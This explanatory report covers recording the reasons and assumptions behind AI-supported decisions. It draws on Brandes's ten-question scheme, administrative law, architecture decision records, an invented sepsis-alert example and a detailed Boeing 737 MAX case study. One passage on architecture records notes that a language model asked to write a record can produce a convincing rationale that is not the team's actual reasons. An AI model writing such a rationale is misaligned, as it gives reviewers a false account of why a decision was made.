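# Recording the Reasoning Behind AI-Supported Decisions So That It Can Be Reviewed Later

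## What a decision record contains and how later reviewers use it

A *decision record* is a document written by the people responsible for an organisation's decision when they make it. It sets out what they decided, who decided it, and the evidence, reasons and assumptions they relied on. Public offices kept such documents long before computers. AI has made the practice more urgent, because organisations now use it to help decide who gets credit, housing, welfare or a job. American federal agencies alone reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact", as Caputo notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026).

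Most of the data these systems leave behind is in a *log*, an automatic record of what a system received, did and produced. A log need not show why anyone relied on the output. Suppose a bank's log shows that a model scored a loan applicant at 0.71 and that a clerk refused the loan three minutes later. Even if the log is complete and accurate, a reader cannot tell from it why anyone at the bank thought 0.71 was grounds for a refusal.

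Brandes (2026) writes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often record the step between them: which rule someone applied, to which material, and with what limits. Later readers then read too much into the outcome, taking "accepted" to mean true and "released" to mean cleared for any use.

Software projects offer a rough measure of how often the reasons for decisions go unrecorded. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 code changes that AI agents had proposed to human maintainers. Of the rejections, 35.7% followed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% came from the project's workflow, and in the other 33.1% the maintainers left no visible reason. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of the agents' skill, because nearly two-thirds of the rejections either came from the workflow or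 were unexplained.

Assumptions are even easier to lose, since people often do not notice they are making them. An *assumption* is something the deciders take to be true without having established it, and which could turn out to be false or stop being true. Assumptions matter most in a *later review*, when someone compares the recorded reasons and assumptions behind a past decision with what is now known. Organisations can leave the timing of that review to chance, or they can set a *review trigger*, which is a date, event or measured value, fixed in advance, that reopens the decision.

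Several professions keep documents that serve some of the same purposes. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A *statement of reasons* is the explanation that the law requires a decision-maker to give to the person affected by a decision. An *override reason*, a much smaller record, is the reason a person gives for rejecting a computer's warning or recommendation. A *case library* is a collection of past decisions or incidents, with commentary, that an organisation keeps so that others can learn from them.

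### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, works backwards from what a reader wants to do with a record. The starting point is a claim that something should have a certain status: that a photograph may go into an advertising campaign, say. The claim is unsettled if neither looking at the photograph nor mechanically applying an agreed rule decides the matter. Somebody then settles it. A reader who was not there, and who has only the record and the items it cites, should be able to do four things:

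- explain why the photograph got its status;
- bound the status, meaning see what people may and may not rely on it for;
- re-derive the decision, or see exactly why nobody can;
- challenge it.

Brandes argues from these uses that a decision record should answer ten questions. To justify each question, Brandes considers a record that answers only the other nine and identifies which use fails.

| | Question | A reader needs the answer to |
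|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did someone assert, and who asserted it? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2 | Why was the matter not already settled? | explain, bound |
| 3 | What material did the decider use? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4 | Who or what decided? | explain, challenge |
| 5 | Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 6 | What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long? | explain, bound, re-derive, challenge |
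| 7 | What does the status not establish? | bound |
| 8 | What must stay true for the status to hold? | bound, challenge |
| 9 | Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat? | re-derive |
| 10 | Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it? | challenge |

Ordinary paperwork tends to leave out the answers to questions 7 and 8. In Brandes's invented example about a photograph, the campaign team asks to use a picture on its own web page and in paid social media. The reviewer approves only the web page, in three countries, for six months, because the licence covers nothing more. The answer to question 7 is that nobody has cleared the picture for paid social media. The answer to question 8, which is where a decision's assumptions belong, is that the licence and the consent of the person pictured must both remain valid. If that person withdraws consent in month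 four, the permission lapses even though no one revoked it, and only a reader who has the answer to question 8 can tell.

Question 2 also keeps the paperwork within limits. Where nothing was in doubt there was nothing to decide, and a log entry will do.

The scheme treats a model's output like any other material considered in a decision. In another of the synthetic cases, human annotators had split two to one over the label for an item in a dataset, and a model had suggested the minority's label. The record lists the model's output among the material (question 3) and separately names the person who settled the matter and the policy that person applied (questions 4 and 5). This separation is worth copying because "the model recommended it" is evidence about a decision but does not identify who made it.

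The list is best treated as a well-argued checklist. Brandes had designed an earlier record format and wrote the list with it in mind, does not claim that the list is the only way to divide the subject, and has not tested whether readers do any better with a ten-answer record than with an ordinary one.

### Correct form, adequacy, fidelity and the right decision

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse, since a record can be good in one respect and useless in another. *Correct form* means that the required fields are present and filled in and the dates do not contradict each other, all of which a computer can check. *Adequacy* means that the record is specific enough for a reader to understand, limit, repeat and challenge the decision, which only a reader can judge. *Fidelity* means that what the record says about the decision is true, including that the stated reasons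 were the real ones. An investigator needs something outside the record to establish fidelity. The fourth property, the *merits*, is whether the decision was right.

Brandes built a set of test records to show that a record can pass validation without containing any reasoning. One had every free-text answer blank, with no claim, rule, rationale or route of challenge, and still passed validation against the format's schema, the formal list of fields it must have. Stricter checks caught that record, but they passed the sample records that came with the format, which were boilerplate. The records for a dispute over a label and the admission of a piece of software gave the same route of challenge, word for word.

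Two other constructed records are more instructive. In the first, Brandes falsified the record of the label decision by changing the dissenting vote and the model's dissenting suggestion to agreement. The falsified record passed every check and read well. An investigator could have exposed it only with the annotation platform's own log, which the person deciding had not written. The second record truthfully described a wrong decision. The system was supposed to flag changes to a clinical trial's registered goals if they were made after enrolment began, but it flagged one made before. Because the record included the start date, the rule and a statement that the system had never compared the dates, anyone who redid the steps would get a different answer and know where to send the objection.

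A sufficient record, in Brandes's sense, must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it records need not be correct. Constructed examples prove that such records can exist, not how common they are, though Brandes also found mostly thin answers in 25 real statements from an EU database. There is some evidence that records become less faithful under pressure. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some respondents described coworkers adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Still, most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive.

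### What to keep from commissioning to investigation

Brandes's ten questions concern a single decision. When an AI system contributed to that decision, the flaw may date from much earlier, when someone bought the system or chose its training data. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) examine the whole process, which they divide into four stages. They call a process *reviewable* if the people running it keep targeted records at every stage, so that an outsider can assess both the process and any one decision it produced.

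At commissioning, managers should record the system's purpose, the case for having it, the process it will replace, and any impact assessment and who carried it out. They should also keep the contract and note whether the supplier must submit to audits.

For the model-building stage, the record should state where the data came from, which methods the developers tried and discarded, and which proxy measures they chose. A developer who uses grade averages to represent "student success" has made a decision that a reviewer may want to dispute. The record should also state how the developers defined a good result. Critics of an American model for predicting reoffending called it racially biased, because among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black people medium or high risk about twice as often as white people. Its developers called it fair, because defendants with the same score reoffended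 at about the same rate whatever their race. In practice no model can meet both definitions at once, so a note that "the model passed its fairness test" is worth little unless it includes the definition.

For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues call for records of the inputs, outputs and system versions, what the screen showed the user, what the user then did, and the consequences for the person concerned. They insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice drifts from the manual. The last stage, investigation, produces its own records of who audited what, why, what they found and what changed as a result.

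Keeping every record can leave a reviewer with too much to sift through, which is no better than having too little. It also raises storage and privacy concerns. Cobbe and colleagues ask that information be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever is likely to demand an account, and a court, a regulator and an internal auditor will want different things. They use the term *unwitting opacity* for the common failure in which staff hide nothing but don't realize that the minutes of the purchasing meeting might matter.

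The approach comes from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. Courts mostly examine how the body reached its decision rather than the outcome. A decision-maker must consider all relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant, and may take advice but may not delegate the decision entirely. A judge can check an automated process against these requirements by looking at which factors the designers selected and what data went in, without understanding how the model works internally.

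Cobbe and colleagues do not specify a format for the records. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific about what to record. *Documentation*, a page of the ICO's guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, suggests that organisations write down the alternative specifications they considered and why they did not choose them. It also suggests tracking each update to a model, so that staff can explain a decision by reference to the version that produced it. The level of detail should depend on the risk, so a system used in recruitment needs more than one that recommends films.

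All this takes time and effort, and Caputo gives an example of how much it can take. The latest revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. The preamble ran to 200 pages, although the law describes the document as a "concise" statement. Each layer of procedure had made some decision easier to review, but together the layers made the system harder for anyone to follow.

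### Reasons given at the time and reasons supplied afterwards

American courts do not let government agencies save themselves much of this effort by waiting until someone asks for their reasons. Brandes traces the rule through three Supreme Court cases. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency acted on. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), it directed judges to use the existing record rather than a new one made in court, and to obtain a fuller explanation from the agency if the original is too thin to review. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), it limited review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action" and treated later grounds as suspect "post hoc rationalization". An agency may elaborate on the reasons it gave at the time but may not add new ones.

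The "record" in these cases is all the material the agency had before it, so it is closer to a file of evidence than to a one-page decision record. The timing rule still carries over to decision records, because neither of the Court's two reasons for it depends on the decision-maker being a public body. The Court said the rule makes agencies answer for what they did and spares everyone else from having to respond to a position that keeps changing.

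Brandes adds the practical point that a reader cannot tell an accurate record written a year later from a rationalisation. The writer may rationalise without being dishonest. Psychologists have shown in experiments that people who know an outcome tend to believe it was more predictable than it was, which is called *hindsight bias*. A manager who reconstructs last year's reasoning after an accident may sincerely remember doubts that nobody voiced.

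One of Brandes's automated checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but it relies on the timestamp, which someone can falsify like any other entry in the record.

Legal systems differ in how far they require decision-makers to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues point out that English law has no general duty to do so. EU law does, and the EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. This is close to Brandes's distinction between adequacy and merits.

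An AI system may change after an agency has explained its use of it, a complication that older law did not face. An agency might justify using a model in March and be running a noticeably different one by June. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a rule specifying when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule that the system applies, so that the agency has to go through a new process. In this report's terms, that is an event-based review trigger. Caputo pairs it with a standing dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, though neither proposal is law.

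### The architecture decision record

Software teams have a format for decision records that is short enough for people to use. Michael Nygard, a programmer, set it out in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company Cognitect. He complained that a newcomer who cannot find the motive for a puzzling old choice is left with "blind acceptance or blind reversal": leaving it alone without knowing whether it still makes sense, or changing it without knowing what it was protecting.

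An *architecture decision record* covers one choice that shapes a software system, in one or two pages. The *context* section describes the technical, political and social forces affecting the choice, in neutral language. The *decision* section states what the team will do, in full sentences beginning "We will". The *status* is "proposed", "accepted", "deprecated" or "superseded". The *consequences* section covers everything that follows from the choice, including unwelcome effects. The team keeps the records with the code and numbers them, never reusing a number. When the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and adds a reference to the replacement. A reader can therefore follow a chain of decisions, in which the consequences of one often become the context of the next.

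Nygard had used the format for only about three months when he published it. Six to ten developers had rotated through the projects in that time, and all of them viewed it favourably. It has since become the standard lightweight format, and *Architecture Decision Record*, an entry on Martin Fowler's website, recommends short decision records outside software too.

Keeping up the habit of recording decisions is harder. Gupta, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, cite a survey of more than 900 software projects with decision records, about half of which had fewer than five. They attribute this to incentives, since the architect has to write the record now but a future maintainer gets the benefit. Their example shows how little a valid record can contain. A team chooses the testing tool Jest because it is fast and well supported, and the listed consequences are that all tests will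 use Jest and can draw on its features. The record includes no drawbacks or rejected alternatives.

Brandes notes that the format has no place to record which authority made the decision, what the decision does not establish, or how to challenge it. A team reviewing its own choices may not need this information, but a hospital or a benefits office would. Nygard's headings also don't include one for assumptions, which have to go under "context". *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) notes that an older template by Tyree and Akerman gave assumptions an explicit place.

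AI coding agents now write and read these records. Gupta and colleagues gave language models the title of a project's next record and asked for the text. The models came closer to what humans had written when they also had the last three to five records than when they had the title alone. But these scores measure only resemblance to the human text. A model cannot determine from a title and some history why the team made a particular choice, so if it produces a convincing rationale, the record will look sound without documenting the team's actual reasons. The software architects in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* let AI generate the document but insisted on human judgment for the reasons, which is about the right division.

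*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026) reports a company's test of its own product, a tool that looks up recorded team decisions for a coding agent. The agent was given eight tasks and scored out of 41 points for following the team's decisions. It scored 46% with the code alone and 95% with the tool. The tool also made the agent write a specification first and consult along the way, which Dillon and Varanasi concede probably helped. Their table suggests that it did, because the unaided agent at least sometimes missed three of the eight decisions that were visible in the code, and lack of information cannot explain those misses.

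Reviewers can also use a record to find where later work departs from the decision. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, had models compare 980 records with the code they governed. The best exceeded 90% accuracy on a hand-checked sample, but all of them did worse when a decision depended on how the team deployed the software or on organisational knowledge. The models were small and far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would probably read code better but would still lack facts that nobody had written down.

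Much of what teams write for agents tells them what to do without recording why. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, estimates that 74% of the directives in such instruction files come without a reason, and that about one project in nine cites an incident or other evidence anywhere in them. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules in similar files about which parts of a program may use which. The existing code already broke 33 of these rules on the day the developers wrote them down, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken. The developers had described the system they wanted as though they already had it. Untested assumptions can easily enter a document this way, and an agent will treat them as fact. *Lore* (2026) offers a partial remedy for records that go out of date, which is to put the reasons for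 each code change in the note attached to it, so that they stay with the change.

### An invented example: the sepsis alert

The hospital, its committee and all figures in this example are invented. The hospital is considering software that monitors patients' readings and alerts a nurse when it detects signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80 of every 100 patients who have sepsis. Its specificity is 85%, meaning that it raises a false alarm for 15 of every 100 patients who do not.

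Neither number is the one a nurse cares about, which is how often an alert is right. That depends on a third quantity, the share *p* of patients who have sepsis:

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{0.80\,p}{0.80\,p + 0.15\,(1-p)}$$

The hospital believes that *p*, the share of patients with sepsis, is 7%. Of 2,000 patients a month, 140 would then have sepsis, and the alert would catch 112 of them. It would also wrongly flag 279 of the other 1,860, so 112 of its 391 alerts, or about 29%, would be correct. The committee accepts this rate and writes its record under Nygard's four headings, adding others for questions his format leaves out.

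> **Record 14. Sepsis alert on wards 3 to 8.** *Status.* The clinical safety committee accepted this decision on 3 March under the hospital's policy on decision-support software. *Context.* Nurses find some sepsis cases late. The supplier's alert had 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity on our own past admissions (validation file attached). Two consultants opposed it because five false alarms for every two real cases may teach staff to ignore it. *Decision.* We will switch the alert on for wards 3 to 8, and a nurse will examine the patient after every alert. We rejected a stricter threshold because it missed too many cases. *Consequences.* We expect about 390 alerts a month, of which about 110 will be right. Nurses will have more work at night. *Assumptions.* We assume that 7% of patients on these wards have sepsis. This is last year's figure, and we have not checked it by ward. We also assume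 that sensitivity and specificity will stay as they were in validation. *Limits.* An alert is not a diagnosis, and the absence of an alert does not rule sepsis out. We have not assessed other wards. *Repeating this decision.* Anyone can redo the arithmetic from the validation file. It is our judgment that the alerts are worth the nurses' time if 29% of them are right. *Review trigger.* We will reopen the decision if fewer than one in five alerts are right over a month. The quality office checks patients' notes and reports the figure. *Challenge.* Any member of staff may write to the committee's chair, who must reply within two weeks.

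In the autumn the hospital moves planned surgery onto the same wards. Surgical patients seldom have sepsis, so the sepsis rate there falls. The people arranging the move have no reason to think about the alert.

| Month | Patients with sepsis, of 2,000 | Right alerts | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 140 (7%) | 112 | 279 | 29% |
| September | 100 (5%) | 80 | 285 | 22% |
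| October | 60 (3%) | 48 | 291 | 14% |

October's share of 14% is below the 20% threshold, so the trigger is met. The log alone would have caused little concern, since the total number of alerts fell only from 391 to 339. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the low share, because with about 340 alerts a month, random variation moves the share by about two percentage points, and October was six points below the threshold.

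The committee checks each assumption in the record. The alert still catches 48 of 60 sepsis cases (80%) and wrongly flags 291 of 1,940 other patients (15%), so the software works as well as it did in March. But the record assumed that 7% of patients would have sepsis, and only 3% do. By the same formula, fewer than one in five alerts are correct once the sepsis rate drops below about 4.5%, so the alert fails the committee's own test on any ward under that rate. Without the record, a new manager who saw that only 14% of alerts were correct might have scrapped a working alert, or decided that sepsis alerts are always that inaccurate and left it running.

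The review also finds a weakness in the trigger, which counts only the alerts that went off. If the sepsis rate had stayed at 7% while the software got worse at detecting sepsis, sensitivity could have fallen from 80% to about 50%, missing half of the patients with sepsis, before the share of correct alerts fell below one in five. The committee restricts the alert to the medical wards, where the rate is still near 7%, and adds a second trigger for missed cases. It writes this up as record 22 and keeps record 14, marked as superseded.

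## Boeing 737 MAX: a written assumption about pilots that was not tested again

Boeing, like the hospital committee in the sepsis example, wrote down the assumptions behind its decision. Its engineers assumed that if an automatic system on the 737 MAX went wrong, the pilots would recognise the fault and begin correcting it within about four seconds. Boeing kept that assumption even after a contrary test result, a redesign of the system and a fatal crash.

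The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it took the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the fuselage. A pilot could undo its command with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

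MCAS was an automated flight control system that used fixed rules and no machine learning. The case is relevant to AI because Boeing relied on pilots to catch the system's mistakes, as organisations often rely on staff to check a model's output.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part in both inquiries. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), one sensor on each aircraft gave a false high reading, which set off MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was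 already out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The power seems to have been back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again.

The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain listed several of the warnings in the maintenance log but left out the switches, so the next crew never learned what had solved the problem.

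### From an assumption about pilots to a single sensor

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects could be, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. A "major" failure may reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload, and the maker must show that its chance is below 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill some people, and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which could destroy the aircraft.

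An unwanted MCAS command could belong almost anywhere on this scale, depending on what the pilots did about it. Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions:

- pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way;
- they would not need exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming;
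- they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

On this basis Boeing rated an unwanted command in normal flight as "major".

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the four seconds to guidance from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had set up this panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine how it had approved the aircraft. The guidance tells test pilots to delay their response to a fault, often by one second for recognition and three for reaction, because an airline pilot would not be expecting it. Manufacturers had come to use this delay to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could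 overcome.

The panel found no studies to support the times in the guidance. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots were expecting.

Boeing's engineers tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, and the pilots recovered. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure behind such a command. That failure would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

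Because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to analyze MCAS further. The journalist Dominic Gates, in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*, describes slides that Boeing showed the FAA in December 2018. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS left out a *fault tree analysis*, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, and a *failure modes and effects analysis*, which examines what would happen if each part failed. Either analysis would probably have drawn attention to the possibility of a false sensor reading. The rating also allowed Boeing to run MCAS on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

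Boeing had rated the same fault "hazardous" if it happened during an extreme high-speed turn, and a "hazardous" rating typically calls for at least two sensors. It avoided this by arguing that an airliner had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in such a turn:

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

The result is well below the "hazardous" limit of 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this approach is not standard in the industry. An FAA safety engineer told Gates that when engineers study engine failure in icy conditions, they assume the ice is there, because an aircraft will eventually meet it. Boeing replied that its method was accepted.

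Neither figure allows for pilots who respond badly. Suppose a false command occurs at the "major" limit of 1 in 100,000, and any crew that mishandles it crashes. Such crashes would stay within the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophes only if no more than 1 crew in 10,000 mishandled the command. A few simulator sessions cannot show that crews are that reliable.

### A slow response and a more powerful system

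Boeing had evidence against the assumption as early as 2012. In an email that November, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later obtained, a Boeing engineer wrote to two test pilots about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a tight turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, had responded in about four seconds. Another had taken more than ten and found the outcome "catastrophic", because the aircraft gained speed that the crew could not control. The engineer asked whether to keep the rating at "hazardous" or raise it, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

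The slow response came from a trained test pilot in a session about this kind of fault, which was a good reason to run more tests with ordinary crews and realistic alarms. One response does not show how often airline pilots would be slow, and this one came in a tight turn, unlike the ordinary climb in which both accidents began. Instead of running those tests, Boeing's engineers copied the result into six successive versions of an internal memo, called a coordination sheet, between 2015 and 2018. They wrote each time, in nearly the same words, that a typical response took about four seconds and that one of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic.

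In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. This made the speed of the pilot's response much more important. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a 0.6-degree command would end by itself after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to have responded. A 2.5-degree command could last about nine seconds. According to the flight recorders, the first commands on the accident flights lasted nine and ten seconds.

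According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator after this change, and it kept the same rating. But none of its simulator tests covered the combined effect of the alerts that a failed sensor would produce. Boeing also did not update its formal safety assessment, because the redesign had added low speeds and Boeing considered high speed the critical case.

Engineers came close to identifying the problem that June. One asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up badly out of trim, but did not think this was a safety matter. At a review meeting on 22 June, engineers discussed false high readings and decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, other systems such as the stick shaker would be reacting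 to the same failure, and MCAS was "small in comparison". The engineers treated the other alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but in the accidents those alarms probably made it harder for pilots to notice what MCAS was doing.

The House committee's staff picked these exchanges out of an estimated 600,000 pages, already knowing about the crashes. Any large engineering project produces emails about problems that never occur, so there is a risk of hindsight bias in reading these exchanges. But the argument in the minutes was weak even at the time, because nobody had tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms at once.

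### What Boeing wrote down and who did not see it

Boeing had recorded much of its reasoning, but often where the people approving the aircraft did not see it. The table draws on the House committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review and Gates.

| Information | Where Boeing recorded it | Who did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed assumptions behind the hazard rating | Internal coordination sheets | The FAA, which received a summary of the hazard assessment |
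| The response of more than ten seconds | Six versions of a coordination sheet | Airlines, pilots, the two most senior managers of the 737 MAX programme and, as far as Boeing can find, the FAA |
| Dependence on one sensor | Engineers' emails and design documents | The chief project engineer, who approved MCAS |
| The judgement that repeated commands were no worse than one | An email summarising the meeting of June 2016 | Anyone relying on the formal certification papers |
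| The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | Later coordination sheets | Readers of the safety assessment sent to the FAA, which still gave the earlier limit |

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff in May 2020 that he had learned of the slow response only while preparing for the interview. He also did not know when he approved MCAS that it could act repeatedly. Under American rules, some Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf, and at least four of them had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the coordination sheets. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the test.

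Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing's managers approved the redesign one morning in March 2016. That same morning, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing tracked many design requirements in a dedicated database but recorded assumptions separately, in the coordination sheets, where they were easy to overlook. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw "no obvious feedback loop" to ensure that the assumptions stayed valid as the design changed. An engineer could therefore quadruple MCAS's power without being prompted to ask whether a four-second pilot response was still quick enough. In terms of Brandes's ten questions, Boeing had answered the one about what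 must stay true but had not attached a review trigger to the answer. Two obvious triggers would have been any increase in MCAS's power and any test in which a pilot took longer than four seconds.

### The decision to keep flying after the first crash

The Lion Air crash gave Boeing and the FAA a reason to re-examine the assumption. The FAA (2020) dates its first risk assessment to 5 November 2018, a week after the accident. Two days later it issued an emergency directive telling crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, as an interim measure while Boeing changed the software.

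In December FAA staff estimated what would happen if Boeing never made that change. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. Even with the directive in force, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing's fix by July 2019. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

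The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this gambling with the public's safety and equates the estimate to one crash every two years. That overstates the risk the FAA thought it was accepting, because the fleet was still small and the fix was only months away. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years averages one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of flying. At that rate, 387 aircraft flying for eight months would have had roughly a 3% chance of another crash.

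However, the estimate depended almost entirely on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would mishandle the fault. If half of all crews would, the same calculation gives more than one expected crash before July. The FAA knew of two flights with the fault. One had crashed, and a third pilot had rescued the other. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the FAA was looking at them only because one had crashed, so they exaggerate how often crews fail. They still made a 99% success rate doubtful, and calculating the estimate for several failure rates would have shown how many more crashes to expect if the assumption was wrong.

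Boeing did no better in its presentation to the FAA on 17 December, in which it repeatedly concluded that there had been "no process violation or non-compliance". It maintained that crews would take the right action if MCAS failed. Gates points out that two crews had not behaved as Boeing expected just seven weeks earlier.

FAA leaders later defended the decision in different ways. Steve Dickson, the FAA administrator, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the accident, but then wrote to the committee that it had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things. He was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate, and the FAA did not tell the committee which of its senior leaders had seen it.

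The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when new data suggested a link between the accidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the FAA consider lowering its tolerance for risk after a fatal crash, perhaps to 10% to 25% of the usual level. It also warned against relying on new instructions to crews. After an earlier accident, the FAA had ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin-altitude warning sounded, but an FAA inspector then watched a crew hear the warning and leave their masks off.

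### The finding on simultaneous alerts

The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that the pilots responded differently on each, and that none of the three responses matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' reactions. Each alert may be useful on its own, but together they add to the crew's workload and make it harder to decide which procedure comes first.

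The NTSB was also concerned that makers of other aircraft had relied on similar assumptions, since the FAA's guidance allowed them. It made seven recommendations, all to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider the 737 MAX safety assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response by pilots, taking account of every alert that might accompany the fault, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
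2. Require the same for all other airliners certified in the United States.
3. Notify foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider whether it applies to them.
4. Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the rules, require manufacturers to document their use, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
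6. Develop design standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which failure to deal with first.
7. Require such tools on airliners.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further on pilot response times. It wanted the FAA to base them on scientific studies that allow for surprise, and to make manufacturers justify the time they assume for each failure and its accompanying alarms. It also proposed tests in which pilots deliberately depart from the designers' assumptions. The same approach would suit an organisation that relies on staff to catch an AI system's errors. The organisation could plant errors in ordinary work, count how many the staff catch, and find out what happens to the ones they miss.

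### Did Boeing declare the assumption or hide it?

Boeing's defence is that it followed the rules, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Its four assumptions were consistent with federal regulations and published FAA guidance, and it used them for all its aircraft. The FAA accepted the hazard assessment based on them. Boeing says it told the FAA many times that it had extended MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the expanded system during test flights. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no breach of FAA regulations.

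The case that Boeing hid something rests partly on a June 2013 plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to an internal email, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. Boeing also argued that MCAS was not novel because a military tanker already had a version of it. But the tanker's version compared two sensors. When reporters asked after the second crash why the airliner's did not, Boeing answered that the two designs were very different.

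The two sides are mostly talking about different things. The general assumption that trained pilots respond quickly and correctly was public, and the FAA shares the blame for never asking what supported it. But the formal papers did not give the FAA the information it needed to question that assumption in this case: the test pilot's slow response, the full extent of the redesign and the reasoning about repeated commands. The 2013 email is good evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny of MCAS, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone deliberately withheld the test result. Scattered paperwork could explain its absence from the formal papers just as well.

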